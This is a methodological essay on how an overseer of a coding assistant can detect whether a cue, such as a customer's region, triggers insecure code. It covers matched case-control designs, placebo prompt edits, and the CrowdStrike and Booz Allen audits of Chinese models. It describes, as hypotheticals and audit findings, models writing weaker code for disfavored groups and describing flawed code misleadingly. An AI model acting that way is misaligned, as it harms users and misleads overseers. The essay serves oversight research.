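The cohort design requires the overseer to have a cue in mind from the start. The case-control design is more useful when the team has flagged responses but doesn't know what caused them, because it can read the requests behind those responses and check one suspected cue after another. The case-control design also saves work if a person has to read each request to check for the cue. Karp (2018), in *Toward eradicating misconceptions on matching in etiological studies*, argues that epidemiology should stop dividing studies into these two types. An overseer with complete logs has some reason to agree, since the logs contain the whole cohort and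 a case-control study only saves work by sampling from it.

Deleting the region from a request and rerunning it is the closest form of cohort matching, because the two requests share almost everything except the cue. But if the overseer chose the request because its response had a high score, part of that score may be due to chance. Fresh responses will then usually score lower even if the deletion has no effect. In the login example, the original response had six flaws, and responses to the edited request averaged two. If ten fresh responses with the region left in averaged three, the region would account for about one flaw rather than four. To estimate the cue's effect, the overseer should compare fresh responses to both versions of the request and leave out the response that prompted the investigation.

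### Three odds ratios

Case-control studies usually report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds of disease among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high among exposed people. Dividing the odds of exposure among cases by the odds of exposure among controls gives the same ratio, so it suits studies in which the investigator has fixed the number of cases and can't estimate the risk of disease directly. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the two groups' risks.

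*Case–control matching* (Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, 2018) uses invented figures from Pearce to show how matching affects this ratio. The population has about 200,000 people, half of them young. Exposure is common among the young, and the disease is more common among the old. The last column gives the crude odds ratio, which ignores age, comparing the cases in the top row with each set of people without the disease.

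| | Young, exposed | Young, unexposed | Old, exposed | Old, unexposed | Crude odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 10 | 100 | 200 | |
| Everyone without the disease | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.86 |
| 390 random controls | 156 | 39 | 39 | 156 | 0.86 |
| 390 age-matched controls | 72 | 18 | 60 | 240 | 1.68 |

The crude ratio in the whole population is (180/210) / (100,000/100,000) = 0.86, which makes the exposure look protective. Within each age group, though, exposure doubles the odds of disease. To find the causal odds ratio for the population, Mansournia and colleagues compare the cases expected if everyone were exposed with those expected if nobody were. Applying the exposed people's risk in each age group to everyone of that age gives about 599 cases, and applying the unexposed people's risk gives about 300, for an odds ratio of 2.00. This calculation assumes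 that age is the only confounder and that nothing important varies within the two age groups.

Age matching changes the crude ratio from 0.86 to 1.68, which is in the right direction but still too low. Pearce explains why using a study of poverty and death that has living siblings as controls. Poverty runs in families, so the siblings will usually be about as rich or poor as the people who died. The share of poor people will therefore be similar in both groups, even if poverty shortens lives. Choosing controls by a feature associated with the exposure changes how often they were exposed.

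This is selection bias, a false association created by the way people enter a study. Age and disease both influence who enters, so selection is a collider, and analyzing only the selected people holds it fixed. The original confounding by age also remains in the population the cases came from.

Comparing people within each age group removes both problems. The Mantel–Haenszel method is a standard way to combine the groups. In each one, it multiplies exposed cases by unexposed controls, and unexposed cases by exposed controls, and divides both products by the number of people in the group. It then adds up each kind of product and takes the ratio:

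(80·18/180 + 100·240/600) / (10·72/180 + 200·60/600) = (8 + 40) / (4 + 20) = 2.00

The same calculation with random controls also gives 2.00, so matching didn't make the adjusted estimate more accurate on average, only slightly more precise. The 95% confidence interval was 1.38 to 2.89 with random controls and 1.42 to 2.81 with matched ones. By the usual large-sample formula, about 535 random controls would have given the same precision as the 390 matched ones. When logs already contain hundreds of thousands of unflagged responses, drawing a larger random sample may be easier than finding good matches.

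In another invented example, Mansournia and colleagues make the effect of the exposure stronger and the effect of age weaker. The true odds ratio is 4, and the interval is 2.65 to 6.03 with random controls and 2.65 to 6.04 with matched ones. Matching doesn't narrow the interval because the cases, 170 young and 160 old, have nearly the same age split as a random sample of controls, which is about half young and half old.

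Pearce notes that age-matched pairs don't have to stay in pairs, because any case can be compared with any control in the same age group. Keeping the 390 pairs separate also gives an odds ratio of 2.00, but with a slightly wider interval of 1.40 to 2.89. Pairs need to stay together when the match is close to individual, as with siblings. An overseer who matched on three levels of difficulty could therefore pool all the responses at each level, but one who made an edited copy of each request should keep each request paired with its copy.

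### The same error in the coding assistant

Suppose the coding assistant answers a million requests, 10% of them hard. Customers mention the region in 40% of hard requests but about 2% of easy ones, because most of the region's customers want software for industrial machinery. When a request doesn't mention the region, the overseer flags 0.1% of responses to easy requests and 1% of responses to hard ones, and mentioning the region doubles both rates.

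| | Easy, region mentioned | Easy, not mentioned | Hard, region mentioned | Hard, not mentioned | Crude odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 40 | 880 | 800 | 600 | |
| All unflagged responses | 19,960 | 879,120 | 39,200 | 59,400 | 9.0 |
| Unflagged responses matched on difficulty | 20 | 900 | 557 | 843 | 1.7 |

With no matching, the odds of a flag are nine times as high when the request mentions the region. Most of this association comes from difficulty. Suppose the overseer uses the cohort design and pairs each of the 60,000 requests that mention the region with an equally difficult one that doesn't. There will then be 840 flags among the requests that mention the region and about 420 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0 with no further adjustment.

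In the case-control design, the overseer matches each of the 2,320 flagged responses with an unflagged response of equal difficulty. Hard requests are only 10% of all traffic but account for 60% of the flagged responses, so matching makes them 60% of the unflagged ones too. Since hard requests often mention the region, the mention appears in 25% of the matched unflagged responses, compared with 6% of all unflagged responses and 36% of flagged ones. The crude ratio is therefore 1.7, which makes the trigger look weaker than it is. The overseer gets the correct ratio, about 2.0 at both difficulty levels, by comparing easy requests with easy ones and hard with hard.

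The bias disappears if the region has no effect. The unmatched odds ratio would then be 4.5, entirely because of difficulty, and the matched odds ratio would be exactly 1. This agrees with Sjolander and Greenland (2013), who found that an analysis of a matched case-control study can ignore the matched features when testing for an effect, but not when estimating its size. So an overseer who matches flagged responses on difficulty but leaves difficulty out of the analysis can still learn that the region matters, provided that difficulty is the only confounder.

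Cohort matching has a smaller weakness of the same kind. Suzuki and colleagues point out that when a matched cohort study also has unmatched confounders, adjusting for those alone may leave bias. An overseer who matched on difficulty and later adjusts for how clearly the customer wrote the request should also adjust for difficulty, because the clear requests in the two groups may not be equally difficult.

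In *Causal inference via propensity scores for case-control studies*, Liu, Koushik and colleagues (2026) develop a form of matching that does control confounding when the investigator starts from cases. It uses the propensity score, which is the probability of exposure given a person's other features. For the assistant, this is the probability that a request mentions the region, given the request's difficulty and whatever else the overseer has recorded. Liu and colleagues estimate the score from controls only. When the outcome is rare, the controls resemble the whole population, so they show how exposure normally varies with the other features.

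The method then matches twice. First it matches exposed controls with unexposed controls that have similar propensity scores, and weights each unexposed control by how many exposed controls it represents. Then it matches each unexposed case with similar unexposed controls and gives the case their average weight. In the coding example, 557 unflagged hard requests mention the region and 843 don't, so each of the 843 gets a weight of 0.66. For easy requests the weight is only about 0.02. With these weights, the 1,480 flagged responses to requests without the region count as 416, which estimates how many flags the region's requests would have produced without the mention. Those requests actually produced 840 flags, so the ratio is again 2.0.

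### Does matching remove confounding or only offset it?

Epidemiologists agree that a matched case-control study needs an analysis that accounts for the matched features, but they have disagreed for decades about what matching does. Pearce wrote in 2016 that it can "introduce confounding" where none existed. Mansournia and colleagues objected that confounding comes from causes in the population, which the choice of controls can't change. On their account, matching leaves the confounding in place and adds a selection bias. In *Bias in matched case-control studies* (2017), Pearce accepted the correction and blamed "lazy use of language", but added that a causal diagram can show that both biases exist without showing their size or direction, or why they should cancel exactly when the exposure has no effect.

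In *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias into the matched case-control design?*, Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024) argue that when each case has an exactly matched control, the selection effect completely cancels the original confounding, whether or not the exposure has an effect. The rest of the selection effect then links the matched feature to the outcome, so the feature behaves like a confounder in the study.

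Both sides would calculate 1.68 and 2.00 from Pearce's figures. Mansournia and colleagues attribute the difference to both confounding and selection bias, while Wan and colleagues attribute it to selection alone. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns causes in the population and the other concerns how associations combine in the sample. Wan and colleagues are right that calling confounding "uncontrolled" poorly describes how matched data behave, especially when there is no effect. But their account doesn't justify using the crude ratio, which they also consider biased.

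Mansournia and Poole (2023), in *Case–control matching on confounders revisited*, found that when there is more than one confounder, matching on one of them can leave the odds ratio biased away from 1, even if the exposure does nothing. The bias left after matching is commonly believed to always pull the odds ratio toward 1, and they found that it does when the matched feature is the only confounder and the associations run in a consistent direction. In that case, an overseer could treat an unadjusted comparison as a cautious estimate, knowing that the real effect was at least as large. But suppose that customers who mention the region also write vaguer requests, and that vague requests lead to more flaws. After matching on difficulty alone, mentioning the region could still look harmful when it isn't.

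They also reject the rule of thumb that matching always makes controls more like cases in their exposure, which Pearce used to explain the sibling study. In Pearce's own figures for age, matching moved cases and controls further apart. Of the cases, 46% were exposed, compared with 50% of the random controls and 34% of the matched ones. In the coding example, matching moved the two groups closer together. An overseer therefore can't assume the direction of the bias and has to adjust for it.

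### How many features to match

Mansournia and colleagues recommend matching on a few strong, well-measured confounders. They suggest this often means age, sex and perhaps one feature with many categories, such as neighborhood or occupation, which is hard to handle in a statistical model. Weaker confounders can go into the model instead, and features unrelated to the disease are best left out. If no strong, well-measured confounder is available, they would not match.

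Matching on strong confounders is worthwhile because a random sample may contain few or no comparable controls. Most cancers become so much more common with age that a random sample of controls would contain few people as old as the patients. Analysts would have to guess how age affects risk at ages where they had almost no controls. Similarly, if nearly all flagged responses came from large jobs in an old programming language, a random sample of unflagged responses might include hardly any such jobs.

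How well the overseer can measure a feature matters as much as how strong the feature is. Suppose another language model rates the difficulty of each request, and half of the variation in its ratings among otherwise comparable requests is random error. Two requests with the same rating will often differ in true difficulty. If the region's requests are harder on average than the comparison requests, matching on the rating removes only about half of the gap in difficulty.

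Loose matching also leaves residual confounding, the part of a confounder's influence that remains after incomplete adjustment. Mansournia and colleagues give the example of sarcoma, a cancer whose risk can change considerably within five years of childhood, so children in the same five-year age group are not fully comparable. The same problem would arise with the coding assistant if each point on a difficulty scale from 1 to 10 added one flaw. An overseer who treats everything from 6 to 10 as "hard" might match machinery requests averaging 9 with other requests averaging 7. The machinery requests would then average two more flaws, even with no trigger involved.

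Pearce notes in the 2017 article that the analysis can be finer than the matching, so an investigator who matched in ten-year age groups can adjust in five-year groups. However, replacing the groups with exact age in a simple regression doesn't work. Matching forces the ratio of cases to controls to be the same in every group, so the apparent risk rises with age within each group and then drops back at the start of the next. Mansournia and colleagues recommend keeping the groups in the model and adding each person's distance from the middle of their group. An overseer who matched on difficulty bands would keep the bands in the model and add each request's distance from the middle of its band.

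Narrower bands reduce residual confounding but make matches harder to find, and this difficulty grows quickly with the number of features. Wan (2026) describes the trade-off in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*. Coarsened exact matching divides each feature into bins and pairs only people in the same bin on every feature. One common program uses a formula based on sample size to set the number of bins per feature, which gives ten for 300 people and 18 for 100,000 requests. With 18 bins per feature, two features produce 324 combinations, but five produce about 1.9 million, far more than there are requests. Many requests would have no match, and the overseer would have to discard them or return to wide bins.

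Wan prefers to match on the propensity score because it condenses all the features into one number. Two people with the same score can differ in every individual feature, but with enough pairs these differences average out. This is a good reason to use the score for estimating the average effect of a cue, provided that the overseer has recorded all the confounders, but a weak reason to use it for judging a single response. A hard request in one programming language and an easy request in another might be equally likely to mention the region, yet one would be a poor reference case for the other. Mansournia and colleagues also warn that investigators who use propensity scores must still think about which features cause what.

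Matching can help with confounders that are almost impossible to measure but easy for matched cases to share. Siblings share many genes and much of their childhood environment, and neighbors share the same air and water, so an epidemiologist who compares siblings or neighbors can partly control for these things without recording them. A second request from the same customer's project would share its old code and programming conventions with the request under review. An edited copy of the request shares far more, and the overseer can make one without searching the logs for a match. Sharing a feature removes misleading differences only if the trigger did not produce that feature. Pairs that are too alike may also differ too little in the suspected cause to show its effect.

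## How should a reference request for a language model be built?

The overseer of a coding assistant can build a reference request by editing the original one. Researchers call this counterfactual prompting. They change only one factor in a request, run both versions and attribute the difference in the outputs to that factor. But an edit also changes the wording, and language models react to wording. The overseer therefore also needs a placebo edit, which should change about as much text as the cue edit does.

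### Changing one factor

A language model can write the edited request. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the researchers list the pieces of information in a question that might influence the answer, such as a person's ethnicity. They tell a language model to change one piece to a specified value and keep the rest of the question the same. The model then comments on whether the edited question contains contradictions. This check is also useful for coding requests. A customer who mentions the region in the first line may ask for its local calendar further down. If the overseer deletes only the first line, the request reads oddly and still hints at the region.

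The overseer also has to decide whether the factor should matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models on matched pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, to make the answers equally good. It separately evaluates cases where those details are relevant to the answer. For the login page, the region could properly affect how the code stores personal data, if local law requires it, but it shouldn't affect whether the code checks passwords. The overseer can avoid most of this problem by using a monitor score that counts only security flaws rather than any difference between two programs.

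### Every edit is a compound treatment

Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, meaning an intervention that bundles several changes. For example, a researcher might change a patient's gender by swapping the pronouns or by replacing the words "patient gender: male", and each edit changes the text's wording, grammar and statistics differently. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if all these edits have the same effect. Epidemiologists call this condition treatment variation irrelevance, and it often fails for language models.

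*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) divides a text into focal language, which expresses the factor of interest, and non-focal language, which is everything else. It defines the isolated effect as the average effect of changing the focal part over all possible variations of the rest. Researchers can only approximate the non-focal part, and a poor approximation makes the estimate invalid. An overseer judging one request has an easier task, because the rest of that request is known and can stay the same in both versions. But changing the focal part may change several things at once. For example, adding a phrase that names a region also makes the request longer and implies that the code has a real customer.

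Yang and colleagues list three remedies from causal inference. A researcher can narrow the edit until its versions are interchangeable, make the change in several ways and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over the versions. They use the third and measure how much of the effect comes from wording alone. An overseer can combine all three. Replacing the region with another region is a narrower edit than deleting the sentence, because the request keeps its length, its grammar and its reference to a place. Trying several replacement regions shows whether the effect depends on the one chosen.

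### Placebo edits of the same size

Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit with a placebo edit of the same prompt. Their main placebo is a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. To calculate the targeted edit's share, they count the tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces and divide by the number of tokens in the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original and gets feedback on how many tokens it has changed. It has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If none succeeds, the researchers keep the closest attempt that does not exceed that share.

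The reference paraphrase should be about as large as the cue edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. With Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers about whether patients could manage at home, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. A paraphrase much larger than the cue edit would make the edit look less harmful than it is, and a much smaller one would exaggerate the harm.

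The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model's answer. Counting changed answers misses a shift from 95% confidence in "yes" to 85%, so Yang and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. If P is the set of probabilities for the original prompt, Q is the set for the edited prompt and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

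JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the original prompt, 70% after the gender swap and 85% after the paraphrase. The answer stays "yes" throughout, but the divergence is 0.047 for the swap and 0.004 for the paraphrase.

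For each prompt, the researchers subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's divergence, which gives 0.043 in this example. A one-sided paired t-test then tests whether the targeted edit moves the answers more than rewording does, by dividing the average difference by its standard error. Pairing is a form of matching, because some prompts leave the model so unsure that any edit moves its answer, and such a prompt raises both divergences.

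### Which effects exceed rewording

On the medical exam questions described earlier, measuring divergence led to the same conclusions as counting changed answers. In the smaller model, divergence averaged 0.101 after a gender swap and 0.096 after a paraphrase, which is not a significant difference. In the larger model, the averages were 0.041 and 0.032, a small but significant difference.

Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with altered versions. Its creators had concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. For each patient, a model answers whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive ones such as "really"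 and exclamations. Four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures of change and two sizes of Llama 3.1 gave 120 tests against matched paraphrases. After a correction for multiple testing, only five were significant, all involving expressive language and the smaller model.

The choice of placebo strongly affected the result. Besides the paraphrases, the researchers tried adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to every description. For the question about managing at home, the table shows how many more answers out of 100 changed after the targeted edit than after each placebo.

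| Edit | Smaller model, fixed sentence | Smaller model, matched paraphrase | Larger model, fixed sentence | Larger model, matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the gender | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add uncertain phrases | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Add expressive phrases | 26 | 17 | 10 | 2 |

The uncertain and expressive edits rewrote more than half of a typical description, and one expressive edit made 222 token changes to a description of 58 tokens. One added sentence was far too small a placebo for edits of this size. Paraphrases often changed too little as well. Of the 196 that were supposed to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within half a point of the target, and the others all fell short, by an average of 27 points. These shortfalls strengthen the negative results but may inflate the one positive result. The gender edits were much easier to match, and 98% of their paraphrases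 were close enough.

A method that finds so few effects might be insensitive, so the researchers ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. For a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

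The method can also find a small effect in a large sample. Yang and colleagues asked two sizes of Qwen3 to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, and recorded the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, which reduces the odds by about 40%. In the larger model, though, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to change its answer. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a population norm could not have revealed this shift in a single biography.

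### Sampling noise and wording noise

Rerunning a request, rewording it and matching the size of the edits deal with different kinds of noise. Suppose the overseer wants to know the typical monitor score for the login request without the region. Responses to one version of the request vary by chance, with standard deviation σ. But several versions with the same meaning also have different typical scores, because wording matters. Call the standard deviation of those typical scores ω (omega). If the overseer writes w versions and runs each one n times, the variance of the overall average is

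ω²/w + σ²/(w·n)

Rerunning reduces only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ω² when there is only one wording. If ω and σ are both 1, ten runs of one wording give a variance of 1.1, while one run of each of ten wordings gives 0.2, so the overseer learns more from the same number of responses by varying the wording. In the variance rule, wording noise is part of the error that reference cases add.

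Matching the size of the placebo and cue edits makes ω comparable between them. Larger rewordings tend to move the score further, so the placebo edit measures the wording noise in the cue edit only if both change about the same amount of text.

This is why most of the MedPerturb effects that exceeded sampling noise did not exceed the effect of rewording. They came mainly from the uncertain and expressive edits. The results of repeated sampling also depended on how random the model's answers were. For the question about managing at home, the gender swap moved the two models' answers by almost the same amount, but only the larger model's shift was significant, because its repeated answers varied less than half as much. A newer technique uses the same random draws for both versions of a prompt, which removes sampling noise from the comparison but not wording noise.

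The divergence measure has a practical limit for the coding assistant. It requires the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, which do not exist for an open-ended task like writing a login page and which some companies do not disclose. The overseer can use average flaw counts instead. Subtracting the effect of the placebo edit from the effect of the cue edit then gives

(original − cue edit) − (original − placebo edit) = placebo edit − cue edit

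The original cancels out. The overseer can simply compare fresh responses to the two edited requests, one with the region and one without it.

### Placebo edits that have an effect

A placebo edit sets too high a standard if it changes something relevant to the answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a patient's description is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. One of their paraphrases changes a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one. Like the gender swap, it changes one token, but a doctor might read it as a slightly worse symptom. If such placebos change the answer for sound medical reasons, a real effect of gender has to be larger to stand out.

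Some placebos interfere with the suspected cause. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), a study of how language models describe Taiwan, cites evidence that converting a Chinese statement from Traditional to Simplified characters, which leaves its content unchanged, moves models toward the Chinese government's position. According to the study, Kimi K3 reportedly passed all ten questions in one test on Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. An overseer who used this conversion as a placebo when looking for political bias would be comparing one political cue with another and might conclude that neither mattered.

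Invented names carry a similar risk. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, included imaginary countries for comparison. Some had names that sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic, such as Zhaodong and Bretherland, and the models' bias varied with how the name sounded. An overseer who replaces the region with an invented one should therefore use several names and look at the result for each before averaging the results.

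Even with a harmless placebo, an unsigned measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence can miss an effect that always goes in the same direction, because it measures how far an answer moves but not which way. Yang and colleagues used an unsigned comparison on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Yet in the unsigned comparison, none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

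A test can detect an effect much more often if it uses the direction of each change as well as its size. Suppose any edit moves the log-odds up or down at random with a standard deviation of 2, and the demographic edit also adds 1 every time. With 70 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the size of the movements would detect the demographic effect about 23% of the time. A test on the signed movements would detect it about 91% of the time, because the random movements largely cancel out. The real spread may be different, so this doesn't show that the DiscrimEval effect is genuine. But an overseer who expects the trigger to add flaws should test for an increase rather than for any change.

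A negative result is also weak evidence if the sample is too small. On the exam questions, the larger model changed its answer 1.4 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, and establishing that difference took 919 questions. Among MedPerturb's 100 patients, the same difference would amount to one or two answers. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their negative results as effects they could not distinguish from rewording, rather than as evidence that the models ignore gender.

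### Did the DeepSeek-R1 audit have a placebo edit?

CrowdStrike's audit of DeepSeek-R1 applied counterfactual prompting to code. The company kept the coding task the same and added up to two phrases to the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". One phrase described the customer, as in "for a financial institution", and the other gave the geopolitical setting, as in "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans.

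The audit had no paraphrases, but some of its phrases could have served as placebo edits. "Based in the USA" has the same form as "based in Tibet" but is not sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's lists contain 13 named organizations, 12 general types of customer and nine geopolitical settings, counting "none" as an option in the last two. Combining every general type with every setting and adding the named organizations gives 121 versions, the number that CrowdStrike tested. If that is how the company built them, it already has responses for an industrial control system based in the USA. It did not publish the rate of insecure code for that version or for most others. It wrote only that several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, led to significantly less secure code than no phrase.

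Press reports supply some of the missing information. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes figures that CrowdStrike gave to the Washington Post before publishing its own account.

| Words added to the prompt | Responses with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
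| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If these figures come from the same experiment, nearly half of the increase from 19% to 27.2% appears before any mention of Tibet. The remaining 4.4 points could be chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points, given 250 responses per version and treating them as independent.

The rate for the Islamic State is too high for chance alone to explain easily, but it is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests that mentioned the group, so the 42.1% presumably covers only the requests it answered. Western models also refuse to help the group, which is notorious everywhere. The result therefore fits CrowdStrike's suggestion that the model associates certain names with bad behavior in general, and it is weaker evidence of a reaction specific to Chinese politics. A commenter on Slashdot proposed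 another explanation, that any irrelevant identity might distract the model, even membership of the Monty Python film crew. A placebo edit could test this.

CrowdStrike did make one comparison with a harmless subject. It asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur group, using several sensitive phrases at once, and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were milder. But the company published no rates for the fan club, and the requests differ in more than politics, since an organization of a persecuted minority has an obvious need for security that a fan club lacks.

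An attempt to replicate the audit did include a control phrase. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes testing two of the sensitive phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. There was no noticeable difference between them. A second test, which used 282 samples and a scanning program instead of a language model as the judge, also showed no noticeable difference.

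The first of these tests was too small to be strong evidence against CrowdStrike. It had 100 responses per phrase, and its judge rated 85% as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase. In CrowdStrike's data, the Tibet prompt multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6. The same multiplication would raise 85% only to 90%, and a test with 100 responses per phrase would detect that difference about one time in five. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% also suggests that the two judges were not measuring the same thing, although both used a scale from 1 to 5.

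Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) came closer to including proper placebos. The consulting firm tested four Chinese models and one American model with the same kind of system prompt. Its 27 conditions included four neutral ones: a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer and a local restaurant. However, the report compares prompts that mention a US federal agency with prompts that have no added phrase. When the prompt mentioned an agency, vulnerabilities rose by 130% for the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen gave no results for the neutral phrases, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder would have done just as badly for a restaurant.

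Because of refusals, only 1,016 of Booz Allen's 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score. Spread evenly, that would be about eight scored responses for each pairing of the five models and 27 conditions, though some conditions had more repeats than others. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also notes that Booz Allen, which recommends banning Chinese models from government use, sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government.

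Other parts of Booz Allen's design handle compound treatments well. One of its personas, an engineer at a US defense contractor, includes statements that all code undergoes rigorous security review and must meet named security standards. The neutral persona lacks these statements, so comparing the two would mix the effect of nationality with that of instructions to be careful. To separate the two effects in tasks that involve finding flaws in existing code, the firm added a persona that mentions only a US federal agency. To study refusals, it wrote pairs of requests with the same task, one about China and one about Russia. This keeps the military or intelligence purpose and changes only the country, a much narrower edit than deleting the purpose.

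For DeepSeek-R1, the narrowest comparison possible with CrowdStrike's existing prompts is between "an industrial control system based in Tibet" and "an industrial control system based in the USA". Both name a place and describe the same machinery, but the test would still need a few other regions in case the model writes unusually secure code for American customers. Detecting a true difference of 4.4 points with 80% probability would take about 1,500 responses per version, or 30 for each of the 50 tasks instead of five.

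## What happens when the baseline is matched on a consequence of the misbehavior?

When an overseer matches on something the trigger has changed, the comparison removes part of the trigger's effect along with the noise. This can happen even if the request was edited carefully, because the overseer also chooses which responses to compare. Suppose the team reruns the login request without the region, and the new responses are about 100 lines longer than the original. If the trigger made the assistant leave out security checks, the original is short because of the misbehavior. If the team then compares it only with reruns of similar length, to make the comparison fair, it will tend to select reruns that also left out checks.

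### Overadjustment bias and its types

Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment bias. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines it as controlling for a mediator between exposure and outcome, or for a variable that the mediator influences (a "descending proxy"). Matching on a variable is one way to control for it. The paper distinguishes overadjustment bias from unnecessary adjustment, which changes the precision of an estimate but doesn't bias it.

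The definition assumes that the investigator wants the total effect of the exposure. Someone who wants only the part of the effect that bypasses a mediator may have good reason to hold the mediator fixed. An overseer checking whether the assistant misbehaved has no such reason, because flaws due to carelessness are as harmful as any others.

*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes a later classification that adds other variables that can cause the same kind of trouble. These include colliders and descendants of the outcome, which are variables that the outcome influences. They also include variables that affect the outcome only through the exposure, but these aren't consequences of misbehavior. The table gives examples for the coding assistant.

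| What the overseer matches on | Role in the causal diagram | Why the comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as how many review steps the assistant skips | Mediator between the trigger and the score | The reference cases are just as careless |
| Length of the response | Descending proxy for effort | The reference cases are somewhat careless |
| Whether the assistant refused | Collider, because both the trigger and a risky task lead to refusals | With the trigger present, the answered requests are mostly for safe tasks |
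| The assistant's own account of the task, written after the code | Descendant of the score, if the assistant describes bad code as a rough draft | The reference cases are also rough drafts |

A feature's role depends on when it arises and what causes it. If the assistant describes the task before writing the code, and the trigger changes that description, the description may be a mediator rather than a consequence of the misbehavior.

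Matching on a proxy removes only part of the mediated effect. In Schisterman and colleagues' simplest model, the whole effect passes through the mediator, and every random error has a variance of 1. If a one-unit change in the mediator changes the proxy by β units, controlling for the proxy leaves 1/(1 + β²) of the effect, which is half when β is 1 and a fifth when β is 2.

Their real example uses data on about 10 million US births. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies. Comparing babies of similar birth weight reduced the ratio to 2.03. Schisterman and colleagues treat birth weight as a proxy for the baby's development in the womb, which smoking can harm. The drop in the ratio can't show whether birth weight is a confounder or a mediator, because adjusting for either can change an estimate by the same amount.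 Analysts often take such a change as a sign of a confounder, and by that criterion they should adjust for birth weight. To recognize it as a mediator, they have to know that the smoking came before the birth weight.

Schisterman and colleagues also found that it is harmless to control for a variable that affects the mediator but isn't affected by the exposure. If a customer asks for no more than 200 lines of code, that limit affects how much the assistant writes, but the trigger can't change the limit. An overseer worried about length can therefore match on the limit instead of the response's length.

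Refusals create a different problem by changing which tasks are compared. Suppose half of all tasks are routine and half are risky, and without the region, the assistant's answers average two flaws on routine tasks and six on risky ones. It answers every routine task and 80% of the risky ones. With the region, it answers 90% of the routine tasks and only 20% of the risky ones, and each answer has one extra flaw. The answers then average 3.8 flaws without the region and 3.7 with it. The average doesn't show the extra flaw because the assistant refuses most of the risky tasks when the region is present.

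Comparing each request with its own edited copy would reveal the extra flaw here, as long as the assistant answered both versions. The overseer should also check the refusal rate, which rises from 10% to 45% in this example. Refusals may have distorted CrowdStrike's results for the Islamic State in the same way.

Matching on the assistant's own account of its work can mislead the overseer even more when the account is accurate. Suppose the overseer treats each account as an estimate of the number of flaws, with an error variance of 1, and chooses a reference case with the same estimate. With σ = 1 and Δ = 3, half of the shift remains, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 42% to 20%. If the accounts were perfectly accurate, the reference case would have exactly as many flaws as the observed response, and the overseer would never find a difference.

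### How much detection does matching on a mediator cost?

Suppose the assistant normally reviews its code in several steps. The trigger makes it skip *a* more steps than usual, and each skipped step leaves *b* more flaws in the code. The trigger also adds *c* flaws directly, for example by making the assistant choose a weaker password scheme. The total shift is then

Δ = c + ab

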